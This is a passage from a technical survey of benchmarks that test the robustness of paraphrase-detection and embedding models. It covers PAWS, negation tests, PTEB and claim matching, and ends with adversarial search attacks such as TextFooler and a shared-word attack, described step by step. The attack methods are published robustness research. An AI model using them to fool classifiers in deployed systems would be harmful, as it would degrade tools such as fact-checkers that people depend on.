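BERT's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 33.5% because it labeled almost every pair a paraphrase, since almost every pair had the word overlap that signals a duplicate in QQP. This score is below the 50% expected from random guessing, but it doesn't mean that BERT learned to invert the answer. Only 31.3% of the pairs in the Quora part are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "yes" would score about 31%. With 677 test pairs, the margin of error is about 3.6 points either way, which makes BERT's result indistinguishable from that program's.

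Changing the threshold would not have fixed BERT's poor performance, because its scores for real paraphrases were hardly higher than its scores for scrambled ones. Its precision-recall area was 35.1, while a model that ranks pairs at random gets about 31.3, the percentage of pairs that are true paraphrases. Raising the threshold until BERT rejected every pair would have lifted accuracy to about 69%, but only because about 69% of the pairs are not paraphrases.

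Training raised ESIM and DecAtt, two neural models from before BERT, to 66.5% and 67.4%, no better than always answering "no". BERT clearly beat that baseline, as did DIIN, a network that compares the words of the two sentences in detail. BERT's score on ordinary QQP stayed at 90.5%.

The bag-of-words model learned almost nothing because it represents a sentence only by its words and adjacent word pairs. After a swap, the individual words are identical and only some of the adjacent pairs change, so the two representations stay close whatever the training data. On the Wikipedia part, where all the models trained on PAWS pairs, the same design got 55.8%, about the same as always answering "no", while BERT got 90.4%.

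BERT's earlier failure on PAWS therefore came mostly from a gap in its training data, while the bag-of-words model failed because of its design. Training on about 6,000 PAWS pairs raised the areas under the precision-recall curve for BERT and DIIN on the Quora part from around 30 to 74, and both were still rising as pairs were added.

The gain carried over only partly between sources. DIIN trained on QQP alone had an area under the curve of 46.0 on the Wikipedia part, close to chance. Adding Quora PAWS pairs to the training data raised this to 70.5, and adding Wikipedia pairs raised it to 92.9.

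Training on scrambled pairs can also make a model give low similarity scores to identical sentences. Annotators sometimes corrected a swapped sentence back into its source, which left pairs of identical sentences in the data. Zhang and colleagues kept these pairs for training because a model trained without them made this mistake.

These results are for 2019 models that processed both sentences specifically for this task. General-purpose embedding models, which must compress each sentence before comparing them, had similar trouble. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) compared the average similarity of paraphrases with that of non-paraphrases for five popular encoders. The encoders separated the two groups on QQP and MRPC, with Sentence-BERT doing best, but all five failed to do so on the Wikipedia part of PAWS.

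### PAWS in six more languages

*PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Professional translators worked from 4,000 of the English Wikipedia pairs, and the final dataset has 23,659 translated pairs. The translators saw each sentence separately, so that the wording of one would not influence the translation of the other. Each translated pair kept the label of the English original.

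The strongest model was a multilingual version of BERT trained on the English pairs and their machine translations into all six languages. "English training only" in the table means the model was not trained on PAWS pairs in the test language.

| Test language | Accuracy, all training languages | Accuracy, English training only |
|---|---|---|
| French | 90.8 | 85.2 |
| Spanish | 90.7 | 86.0 |
| German | 89.2 | 82.2 |
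| Chinese | 85.4 | 75.8 |
| Korean | 83.9 | 71.7 |
| Japanese | 83.1 | 70.5 |

A model that always answered "no" would score about 55%, so even the weakest of these results shows transfer. Yang and colleagues suggest that scores were lower in Chinese, Japanese and Korean because these languages differ more from English in structure and because machine translation worked less well for them.

Some of the errors come from the data. Translators worked on one sentence at a time, so they could translate a name differently in the two sentences of a pair. In one Chinese pair, the names of several American councils stayed in English in one sentence and were translated into Chinese in the other. The best model classified 61.7% of the test pairs correctly in all seven languages, including English, and got 32 pairs wrong in all seven. Most of the 32 were hard or highly ambiguous, and some had wrong labels.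 For example, the dataset counts "Sarah married Lea Thomas Wright Hill" as equivalent to "Thomas Wright Hill married Sarah Lea", although the first sentence makes the bride's surname, Lea, part of the groom's name.

### Negation

A swap in PAWS can exchange people, places, dates or adjectives, so a low score does not show which changes in meaning a model misses. Other tests make one kind of change at a time. Negation is an obvious one to test, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly all its words in place.

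In one example from *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) uses nine embedding models to compare a headline with a paraphrase and with a negated version that Cao added. The headline, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and the paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", come from the STS Benchmark, where people rated them as nearly equivalent (0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1). Eight models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. One of the eight, gte-base, gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

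This example is harsher than average. Cao took STS Benchmark pairs that people had rated at least 0.8 for similarity, used a rule-based tool to negate the first sentence of each, and checked whether a model placed the original sentence closer to its paraphrase or to its negation. Eight embedding models chose the paraphrase 77.25% of the time on average, ranging from 72.6% to 83.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

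For pairs that people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the models scored the negated sentence as closer to the original than the paired sentence in 51.57% of cases. Whether these count as errors depends on how similarity is defined. They are clear failures for a system that decides whether two statements are equivalent. Cao argues that the STS scale mainly measures shared topic, which a negated sentence has, but a contradiction should still score below a sentence that differs only in some details.

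SemAntoNeg, a harder benchmark, combines negation with antonyms. A model has to choose the correct paraphrase from three candidates, for instance by matching "the shop is open" with "the shop is not closed". The same eight models averaged 58.6%, where chance is 33.3%. Two older embedding models scored 31.3% and 35.3%. Building an embedding model from an LLM does not guarantee a high score. Of three such models that Cao also tested, one with 7 billion parameters reached 81.8%, but another of about the same size scored only 58.5%.

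Cosine similarity gives every entry of an embedding the same weight, which is part of the problem. Cao measured how much more each entry contributed to the similarity of paraphrases than to that of negated pairs, then gave more weight to the entries that separated the two, without changing the models. Average accuracy on the simple negation test rose from 77.25% to 81.93%, while agreement with human STS ratings fell by about one point. On SemAntoNeg, weights learned from just 200 training examples raised the average from 59.2% to 73.7%. The embeddings therefore hold some information about negation that ordinary cosine similarity underuses.

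In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) retrained an embedding model instead. They started from MPNet, a widely used model that gave "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" a cosine similarity of 0.81, higher than the 0.78 it gave the first sentence and "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

They asked GPT-3.5 to write four kinds of negation and two kinds of hedging for each of tens of thousands of sentences. They then trained the model to place each sentence closer to its hedged versions ("will probably go") and further from its negated ones ("will not go"). After training, the hoax sentence scored 0.39 and the "no doubt" sentence 0.85. On a set of altered biomedical statements, the Spearman correlation with the intended order rose from 16.2 to 47.3.

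The retraining lowered the model's average across 56 general MTEB datasets from 58.8 to 57.1, its STS score from 80.3 to 77.5, and its retrieval score from 43.1 to 35.8. Treating hedged sentences as close matches also won't suit every system. A fact-checker, for example, would not want to exchange "the drug works" and "the drug reportedly works", even though they are close in topic and direction.

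Small edits are harder to detect in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" produced a cosine similarity of 0.96 under SONAR, an embedding model. Negating one of the sentences produced a similarity of 0.98, higher than for the pair that agreed in meaning.

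### Editing a sentence's meaning directly

Inserting "not" is easy to automate, but other changes, such as swapping who did what to whom, require some analysis of the sentence. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) edits a graph of the sentence's meaning, using a scheme called Abstract Meaning Representation. Nodes stand for things and events, and labeled links show how they relate. In the graph for "The snake bites the tiger", one link marks the snake as the biter and another marks the tiger as the one bitten.

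A parser turns the sentence into a graph, a rule changes one part of it, and a generator turns the result back into English. There are five rules:

- Negation adds a "not" to part of the graph.
- Role swap exchanges two nodes, so the tiger bites the snake.
- Antonym replacement substitutes an opposite, such as "small" for "big".
- Underspecification deletes a detail, such as whom the snake bit.
- Hypernym substitution uses a broader term, such as "animal" for "snake".

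Each test item has an original sentence, a true paraphrase and an edited sentence, called a foil. The model passes if it places the original closer to the paraphrase than to the foil. To remove failed edits, Li and colleagues used a separate model to detect contradictions between sentences, and kept only foils it classified as contradictions with over 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of the remaining foils and found that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them. Roughly 40% were less fluent than the original sentences.

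The researchers tested 29 embedding models on two sets of paraphrases. In the first, taken from PAWS, the original and its paraphrase shared about 90% of their combined vocabulary. In the second, written by ChatGPT, they shared about 40%. LaBSE, a multilingual model, was right 97.3% of the time on the PAWS set and 55.3% on the ChatGPT set. The best model on the ChatGPT set, sentence-t5-large, reached 82.0%. Six of the 29 fell below 50%, meaning that they usually scored the foil, which copies the original's wording, as closer to the original than the true paraphrase. The kinds of edit were much the same in both sets, but models are much more likely to make this mistake when the true paraphrase uses different words from the original.

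#### Which edits cause the errors

Li and colleagues conclude that models handle negation and antonyms worst. For each of five edits, they give a percentage that they describe as how often the edit confuses a model. But the five percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the errors. If so, they have to be compared with how common each edit was in the test. The first column of figures below pools the two sets.

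| Edit | Share of foils | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 30% | 31.0% |
| Negation | 37% | 29.2% |
| Role swap | 16% | 20.8% |
| Underspecification | 10% | 10.3% |
| Hypernym | 8% | 8.7% |

On this reading, negation and antonyms cause 60% of the errors mainly because they make up two thirds of the foils. Role swaps cause about a third more errors than expected from their share of the foils, and negation causes about a fifth fewer.

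The results for broader terms and deleted details also need care. "An animal bites the tiger" does not contradict "The snake bites the tiger", so the filter removes most such foils, and those that remain can be unusual. In one published example of a deleted detail, "The reason for the crash is not known" became "The reason for the crash was known", which is a change of negation instead. Some foils also contain accidental changes, such as the name of a minister, David Willetts, becoming "David Blankts". An invented name may make a foil easier to reject for reasons unrelated to the intended edit.

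The models' scores on this test had a Spearman correlation of only 0.54 with their MTEB rankings. Sentence-t5-large came first here but 16th of the 29 on MTEB, while the MTEB leader, cde-small-v1, came 19th here. A developer who chooses an embedding model from a general leaderboard could easily miss the one that best detects changes in meaning.

#### The same edits across languages

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) applies four of the edits, all but underspecification, to English sentences that already have translations in other languages. For example, it changes "The doctor believes the treatment works" to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The model then has to place the translation, for example in Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland, closer to the original English sentence than to the edited one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

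The translations come from three collections that cover 200, 61 and 275 languages. The validity filter is looser than the one in Sentence Smith. It removes a foil when it predicts that the two English sentences follow from each other, or that either one very probably follows from the other. In a manual check of 200 pairs from each collection, at least 99% were valid.

Averaging the published scores of all 17 models gives the following accuracies.

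| Edit | 200 languages | 61 languages | 275 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 83.7 | 84.1 | 76.8 |
| Antonym | 79.9 | 83.1 | 70.3 |
| Hypernym | 79.2 | 83.2 | 70.8 |
| Role swap | 78.6 | 80.7 | 71.1 |

Negation is the easiest edit in every collection, though only by a small margin in the second. This agrees with the Sentence Smith results after adjusting for the number of foils of each kind. Even so, the average model gets about one in six negated pairs wrong in the first two collections and nearly one in four in the third.

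Word overlap is less likely to explain these errors, because the translation usually shares few words with either English sentence. But a model can fail either because it misses the edit or because it handles the other language poorly. Language clearly matters, since average accuracy in a language correlated with the amount of text in that language in a common training corpus (Spearman correlations of 0.77 across the first collection and 0.73 across the third).

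In the 275-language collection, accuracy was 16.0% lower for paragraphs than for sentences, even though each edit changed only one sentence. A changed "not" may therefore be even harder to detect in a whole document than in the single sentences that most of these tests use.

Larger models did better within the Qwen3 embedding family, where the versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 69.1%, 75.2% and 80.1% over the three collections. The much smaller LaBSE, released years earlier, averaged 87.9%. LaBSE was trained to match sentences with their translations, which gives it an advantage on this test, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of suitable training than of the effect of size in general.

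### Numbers and units

Quantities allow a stricter test because arithmetic determines which are equal and how far apart the others are. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (September 2026), Opitz and Michail tested 24 embedding models on short phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters". The phrases covered length, mass, volume and time, and included negative numbers and scientific notation.

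For each phrase, the researchers ranked the others by cosine similarity and by true distance, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation. This is the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The researchers multiplied it by 100, so a perfect match scores 100 and random ordering scores about 0. The best model, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scored 50.3. The mean was 35.8, which means the average model correctly judged which of two quantities was closer to a third 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

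Neither larger nor newer models clearly did better. The Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 38.4, 39.5 and 37.2, and the older LaBSE and MPNet models beat all three.

Opitz and Michail checked whether the embeddings contained the right information but weighted it badly, as Cao had found for negation. They trained a simple linear model to predict distance using the differences between embeddings. On held-out phrases, the mean correlation rose only from 33.4 to 36.4, and no model scored above 52. Reweighting therefore helped much less here than on the negation tests.

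Spelling explains the scores better than numerical closeness does. Several models showed a checkerboard pattern, scoring 2.5 as more similar to 7.5 than to 3, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both end in ".5". To test this more directly, the researchers took 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals and compared their embedding similarities with numerical closeness and with the number of edits needed to turn one string into the other, counted in characters or in the model's own tokens. For 19 of the 24 models, at least one string measure matched the similarities better than numerical closeness did. The contrast was greatest for Google's EmbeddingGemma, whose similarities had a correlation of 51.6 with string similarity and 3.3 with numerical closeness.

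This evidence is correlational and comes from isolated phrases and bare numbers. A paraphrase model also doesn't need to place 5 meters closer to 6 than to 9, as long as it distinguishes all three. It does need to recognize when two quantities are equal, which the unit conversion tests measure directly. Equal quantities in different units should have a similarity close to 1 at every size. In the two models that Opitz and Michail discuss in detail, no pair of units came near this consistently; the best case, seconds and milliseconds in the smallest Qwen3 model, reached about 0.9. They argue that any model of semantic similarity should place "2 kilometers" closer to "2000 meters" than to "2 meters", and suggest that current training doesn't encourage this enough. Matching by spelling is still useful for product codes and version numbers, where a similar string often indicates a related item.

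## Pairs that share meaning but differ in wording

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" as an example of two texts with the same meaning. They have no words in common. A model that labels them different produces a false negative. On a question-and-answer site, this kind of error leaves duplicate questions unmerged.

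A model that relies on shared words will tend to reject paraphrases that differ in wording, for the same reason it accepts the scrambled sentences in PAWS. Training it on PAWS doesn't necessarily fix both problems.

### Simple paraphrases that models miss

*PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) takes 167 pairs from the annotation guidelines for Abstract Meaning Representation, the graph scheme behind the Sentence Smith edits. The guidelines list differently worded sentences that should get the same graph, so the pairs' equivalence is hardly in doubt. Most are short, such as "The boy desires the girl to believe him" and a version in which he "has a desire to be believed" by her. Because all the pairs are paraphrases, the only possible errors are false negatives.

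The researchers trained XLM-R, a multilingual model similar to BERT, on English PAWS pairs. It got only 15.2% of the PAWS-X test wrong but missed 31.4% of the guaranteed paraphrases. It also accepted 46.6% of a set of STS pairs that people had rated 3 or lower, so it wasn't simply too strict.

They also prompted the 8-billion-parameter LLM Llama 3. It missed 9.0% of the guaranteed paraphrases when asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases" and 34.7% when asked whether they were "semantically equivalent". The second wording reduced false positives on the STS pairs from 12.9% to 2.4%, so rewording the prompt had much the same effect as raising a threshold. Adding four PAWS examples to the first prompt also made the model stricter, increasing the share of paraphrases it missed to 29.9%. It rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl" under every version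 of the prompt. This is a small model from 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to current LLMs.

### The Adversarial Paraphrasing Task

Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, paid crowd workers to write harder pairs. They showed workers a sentence, from either MRPC or a machine translation of Czech text, and asked for one with the same meaning but as different a structure as possible. They required that a reader be able to infer each sentence from the other, and warned workers that replacing a word with a synonym would probably earn nothing.

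A program set the payment for each submission, in dollars:

reward = m / (1 + e^(5b))²

Here m is 1 if each sentence implies the other and 0 otherwise, and b is the pair's score under BLEURT, a learned similarity metric that usually falls between −2.2 and 1.1. A worker earns 25 cents for an equivalent sentence with a BLEURT score of 0 and 99 cents for one with a score of −1. A pair passes the task if m is 1 and the BLEURT score is at most 0.5. At a score of 0.5, the reward is less than a cent. Workers could check the reward and revise their sentence before submitting it.

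They made 5,007 attempts to paraphrase 1,631 sentences, and 53.1% of the attempts passed. About three quarters of the sentences got at least one passing paraphrase. The dataset includes all the attempts, so the 1,775 that failed the equivalence check serve as non-paraphrases.

A large version of RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, checked each pair for equivalence by testing it in both directions. It accepted "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!", and in a machine-written pair it rejected a rewording that added "Florida" after "Fort Lauderdale". BLEURT made mistakes too. It gave "Treatment successful" and "The treatment was succesful" a score of −0.871, worth 97 cents, although they are worded almost identically. Some pairs in the dataset are therefore much closer in wording than their scores suggest.

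Nighojkar and Licato then tested a smaller RoBERTa that they had trained on Twitter pairs to detect paraphrases. They also trained T5, a text generator, using the same reward as for the workers, and added its outputs to the training data. The table gives results on 1,261 held-out human-written pairs. Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a model that ignores the text scores about 0 however unbalanced the labels are.

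| Training data added to the Twitter pairs | Matthews correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.743 |
| 3,746 human-written pairs | 0.440 | 0.809 |
| About 138,000 machine-written pairs | 0.437 | 0.716 |
| Both | 0.525 | 0.816 |
| (Always answering "paraphrase") | 0 | 0.78 |

Before the extra training, the detector had a lower F1 score than a program that always answers "paraphrase". It wasn't strong on ordinary pairs either, with a Matthews correlation of 0.358 on MRPC, so the harder wording explains only part of its poor result. Training on the human-written pairs helped about as much as training on 37 times as many machine-written pairs.

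The same RoBERTa checker labeled both the training pairs and the test pairs, so some of the detector's improvement may come from learning to reproduce the checker's labels, including the wrong ones. A test set labeled by people would separate this effect from any improvement in recognizing paraphrases.

### PTEB: new paraphrases for every test

Once a test set is public, later models may train on it. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, try to avoid this by generating new paraphrases each time the test runs. Their Paraphrasing Text Embedding Benchmark takes datasets from MTEB, has an LLM reword the texts, and compares an embedding model's scores on the original and reworded versions. (SAGE, another benchmark from 2025, changes texts by fixed rules such as synonym replacement.)

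Frank and Afli first chose an LLM to judge whether paraphrases keep their meaning. They had three open models rate the sentence pairs in nine English STS datasets on a scale of 0 to 5, and picked Google's Gemma 3 27B because its ratings had the highest Spearman correlation with the human ones. The three models were less reliable on long texts, with an average correlation of 64.5 for texts of 20 words or more, compared with 83.0 for sentences of under five words.

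The researchers then compared the same three models as paraphrasers. They used Gemma to rate how well each paraphrase preserved the meaning, and also measured speed and edit distance (the number of word edits divided by the length of the longer text).

| Model | As judge: correlation with people | As paraphraser: meaning kept (0–5) | Edit distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.2 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
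| gpt-oss-20b | 80.0 | 4.44 | 0.55 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9 | 4.39 | 0.63 | 5.35 |

They chose Gemma for this role too, because it changed the most words and ran fastest, although it had the lowest score for preserving meaning.

Gemma rewrites the sentences, the embedding model scores the rewritten pairs, and the evaluator compares those scores with the human ratings of the original pairs. Frank and Afli ran this six times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over the nine STS datasets.

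| Embedding model | Original | Paraphrased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.90 | 79.87 | −5.03 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 84.43 | 79.34 | −5.09 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 81.45 | 78.75 | −2.70 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 80.35 | 75.39 | −4.96 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 69.31 | 67.62 | −1.69 |

The mean drop was 3.90 points, and the largest was 10.47 points on STS12. Without STS12, the mean would be about 3.1. Frank and Afli don't explain the size of the STS12 drop. The dataset comes from the first STS competition, for which Gonzalez-Agirre and the other organizers drew pairs from paraphrase datasets and machine translation evaluations, among other sources. In pairs from translation evaluations, a low rating may reflect an awkward or wrong phrase, and a paraphraser that fixes the phrase would change the correct rating. On STS22, whose texts average 461 words, scores rose slightly.

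Larger models were not more robust. The Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters lost 4.2, 5.5 and 5.0 points, although the largest had the highest score on the paraphrases. By contrast, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that larger models in the same family generally lost less search quality when queries varied, so the effect of size seems to depend on the task.

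The effect of paraphrasing also varied by task. On a task of sorting banking questions by intent, the five models lost an average of 5.8 points. On Twitter paraphrase pairs, three models got worse and two improved, for an average loss of only 0.2 points. The effect was much larger in other tests. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to reword the correct completions in a test of factual knowledge, and more than two thirds of the retrieval models' previously correct predictions became wrong.

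### How much of the drop comes from changed meaning?

Frank and Afli take the drop as a sign that embedding models rely partly on specific words instead of meaning. This follows only if the original human ratings are still accurate for the rewritten pairs.

Even small changes in meaning could account for the entire average drop. Suppose people rated the rewritten pairs from scratch and their new ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the old ones. A model that handled the new pairs just as well as the old ones would fall from 80 to roughly 76 (0.80 × 0.95), provided its errors were unrelated to the changes in meaning. Running the test six times doesn't rule this out, because the same paraphraser can make the same kinds of mistake every time.

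Gemma's average rating of 4.26 out of 5 doesn't show how often the meaning changed. The rating instructions described anything from 4 to 5 as essentially the same meaning, and LLMs sometimes score near-equivalent pairs lower than people do, as El Assadi and colleagues found with "Islamist" and "Islamic". Other judges gave Gemma's paraphrases average scores from 4.22 to 4.68, so the choice of judge alone can change the average by nearly half a point.

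LLM judges can also be too lenient. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that they often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they resembled riddles. PTEB used LLM judges for English, while people rated 400 paraphrases in eight other languages. The human ratings averaged 4.05, ranging from 4.43 for Arabic to 3.34 for Hausa, where 13% of the pairs were rated zero.

Changed meaning is still unlikely to explain the whole drop. If it did, models should lose roughly the same proportion of their scores, since the problem with the ratings affects them all. But all-mpnet-base-v2 lost 6.2% of its score and E5-Mistral-7B lost 3.3%, although they started only about a point apart. The models therefore seem to have some sensitivity to wording, but the 3.90 points do not measure it.

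Stricter filtering would give a better estimate. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) kept only paraphrases that every judge accepted as equivalent, and found that LLMs' answers to math and factual questions were about as inconsistent as before. Applying the same filter to PTEB, or having people re-rate a sample of the rewritten English pairs, would show how much of its drop remains.

The five models in PTEB rank in the same order by average score before and after paraphrasing, so the averages lead to the same choice of model either way. The order changes on some individual datasets. On STS12, Qwen3-Embedding-8B led E5-Mistral-7B by 5.6 points on the original pairs but trailed it by 1.0 on the paraphrases.

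### What a regenerated test gains and loses

Regenerating a test makes it useless for a model to memorize the exact wording of the items. It also provides many versions of each item, so an evaluator can measure how much a score depends on particular phrasing. In PTEB, the standard deviation between runs was below 0.1 points on one large STS dataset but between 1.0 and 2.2 on a biomedical one, a difference that a fixed set of paraphrases would have hidden.

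Paraphrasing only partly solves the problem of training on test data, because the underlying pairs and their ratings stay the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, count a test item as contaminated even when the training data contain only a reworded version, though they note that researchers disagree about this. New questions are a stronger safeguard. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) tested LLMs on questions from a private bank, and the resulting ranking correlated with rankings from two public benchmarks at only about 0.65 to 0.72. PTEB's unchanged order could mean that memorization had little effect on the ranking of these five models, or that paraphrasing doesn't remove enough of that effect.

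A PTEB score depends on the paraphraser, its prompt and the random seeds as well as on the embedding model, so if one laboratory uses Gemma 3 and another uses a newer LLM, their scores won't be comparable. When Frank and Afli tried four wordings of the paraphrasing prompt on all-mpnet-base-v2, its score varied by 0.92 points, more than the 0.53 points separating the top two models in the table above. In a preliminary comparison on one dataset, the paraphraser that changed the most words also caused the largest drops for four of the five models.

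Open models reduce this problem, since everyone can run the same version with the same settings. An evaluator can also save the paraphrases and test every model on them, but publishing them creates another fixed benchmark. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of coding systems, recommends fixed benchmarks for comparing methods and changing benchmarks for testing the latest models, where contamination is the main concern. The same approach makes sense for similarity models.

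### Edited claims and their fact-checks

The tests described so far use rewordings meant to preserve meaning as closely as possible. An application may also need to match texts whose meanings differ somewhat. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) examines fact-checking systems that use embedding models to find an existing fact-check for a claim circulating online. People change such claims as they share them, and the system should still find the right fact-check.

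The researchers applied six kinds of edit, most of them in a light and a heavy version:

- Casing, up to writing the whole claim in capitals.
- Typos, abbreviations and slang.
- Negation, such as saying that Covid-19 is "not" as deadly as the flu, and double negation.
- Replacement of one or all of the names, as when a Harvard study becomes an Oxford study.
- Rewriting by an LLM.
- Translation into African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish or Jamaican Patois.

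GPT-4o wrote all the edits except the casing changes, then checked that the original fact-check still applied and that the result sounded like something a social media user would write. Three of the researchers reviewed 60 edits and agreed that every edit GPT-4o had accepted was valid. But GPT-4o had rejected nearly half of the edits they considered valid, so the test may leave out some of the harder ones. They reviewed typos, names and dialects, but not negation, where validity is most open to dispute.

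The metric is mean average precision over the top 20 results. If a claim has one matching fact-check, the claim scores 1 when that fact-check comes first, 1/2 when it comes second and 0 when it is outside the top 20. The table shows how many points (hundredths) three of the twelve retrieval models gained or lost on a set of tweets. The reranked figures come from reordering the first 50 results for both the original and the edited claims.

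| Edit | mpnet | mpnet, reranked | Sentence-T5-large | Sentence-T5-large, reranked | SFR-Mistral | SFR-Mistral, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 0.0 | +0.1 | −9.9 | −4.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Heavy typos | −8.4 | −4.7 | −5.4 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Single negation | +0.2 | −6.7 | −27.2 | −18.5 | −1.2 | −6.4 |
| All names replaced | −9.8 | −1.3 | −5.4 | −1.5 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Heavy LLM rewrite | +1.8 | −1.7 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
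| Nigerian Pidgin | −8.5 | −6.3 | −3.2 | −4.0 | −1.2 | −0.9 |

SFR-Mistral, built from a 7-billion-parameter LLM, was much more robust than the two smaller models. On a second dataset, where the task was to match tweets to full fact-check articles, replacing all the names still lowered its score by 9.4 points, and reranking didn't help. The largest drop on the first dataset was 35.4 points, when all-distilroberta-v1, a case-sensitive model, processed claims written entirely in capitals. Converting the text to normal case first would avoid this drop.

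Sentence-T5-large lost 27.2 points on negated claims, yet it was the best of 29 models at detecting changed meanings in the harder half of the Sentence Smith test. Magomere and colleagues suggest that its training taught it to separate contradictory sentences. That helps when a system must distinguish a claim from its denial, but hurts when it must match claims to fact-checks, because the same fact-check answers both.

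Reranking recovered most of the loss from replaced names on the first dataset and about half of mpnet's loss from typos. It cannot recover a fact-check that the first model did not rank in the top 50. It also increased the loss from negation for mpnet and SFR-Mistral, apparently because the reranker is sensitive to negation too.

The researchers tried three ways to improve mpnet. Fine-tuning trained it on 1,195 claims with their fact-checks. Distillation used about 71,000 pairs, each with two versions of the same claim, to train a copy of the model to give both versions the embedding that the original model gave the first. Normalization did not change the model, but used GPT-4o to rewrite each claim in a standard form before the search. The scores below are for the first search, without reranking.

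| Method | Before typos | With typos | Before Pidgin | In Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged mpnet | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Distillation | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Normalization | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuning and normalization | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Fine-tuning raised the score on claims with typos by 9 points and on the original claims by 14, so the gap between them grew. Normalization alone closed the gap but didn't improve the score on the original claims much. Combining the two gave high scores on both sets of claims but required an LLM call for each claim.

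Magomere and colleagues also tested the methods on 721 new, unedited claims from a different period and platform. Unchanged mpnet scored 0.53. Distillation raised this by about one point, fine-tuning by seven, and fine-tuning with normalization by ten, to 0.62. NV-Embed-v2, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model, scored 0.64 without any of these methods.

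## Attacks that search for a model's errors

PAWS and PTEB generate their altered texts without using the answers of the model under test. A search attack uses those answers to decide what to try next. It queries the model with a pair of texts, finds which words most affect the answer, tries replacements that satisfy its validity constraints, and stops at the first error. Each model is therefore tested on its own set of texts, which usually makes the test harder than a fixed one, but the result also depends on how long and how well the attack searched.

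### TextFooler's greedy search

TextFooler set the pattern for many later attacks. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who sees the model's probability for each answer but not its internals. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Rank the words by the size of the fall.
2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Drop those that change the sentence too much according to an embedding model.
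3. If a replacement makes the model err, stop. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the probability most and go on to the next word.

The search is greedy because it never reconsiders a replacement. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% with an average of 60 queries per pair. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 59.2%. Much of the attack's effect therefore came from finding the words that most influenced BERT's predictions.

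The texts that fooled BERT fooled other models less often. Two older networks still answered 58.2% and 54.6% of them correctly, which is why AdvGLUE is easier for models that its attacks did not target. The 4.0% figure is probably too low because TextFooler's validity checks were loose.

*destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla, still counts TextFooler among the standard baselines, but other attacks need less information from the model. SSPAttack works even when the model returns only a label. As *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes it, the attack first replaces many words at once to change the answer, then restores as many of the original words as it can. *Confidence Elicitation* itself adapts guided word replacement to LLMs by asking the model how sure it is and using the reply in place of a probability.

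### Editing the words that two sentences share

On sentence pairs, TextFooler edits only one sentence. *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification* (Shi and Huang, 2019) presents an attack that edits both.

For a true paraphrase, the attack replaces a word that appears in both sentences with the same new word in each. In one pair from QQP, the questions asked about the ultimate "purpose of life" and the "purpose of life, if not money". The attack changed "purpose of life" to "measure of value" in both questions. Because both changed in the same way, they should remain paraphrases. BERT classified the original pair as paraphrases with 99.4% confidence, but classified the modified pair as non-paraphrases with 85.2% confidence.

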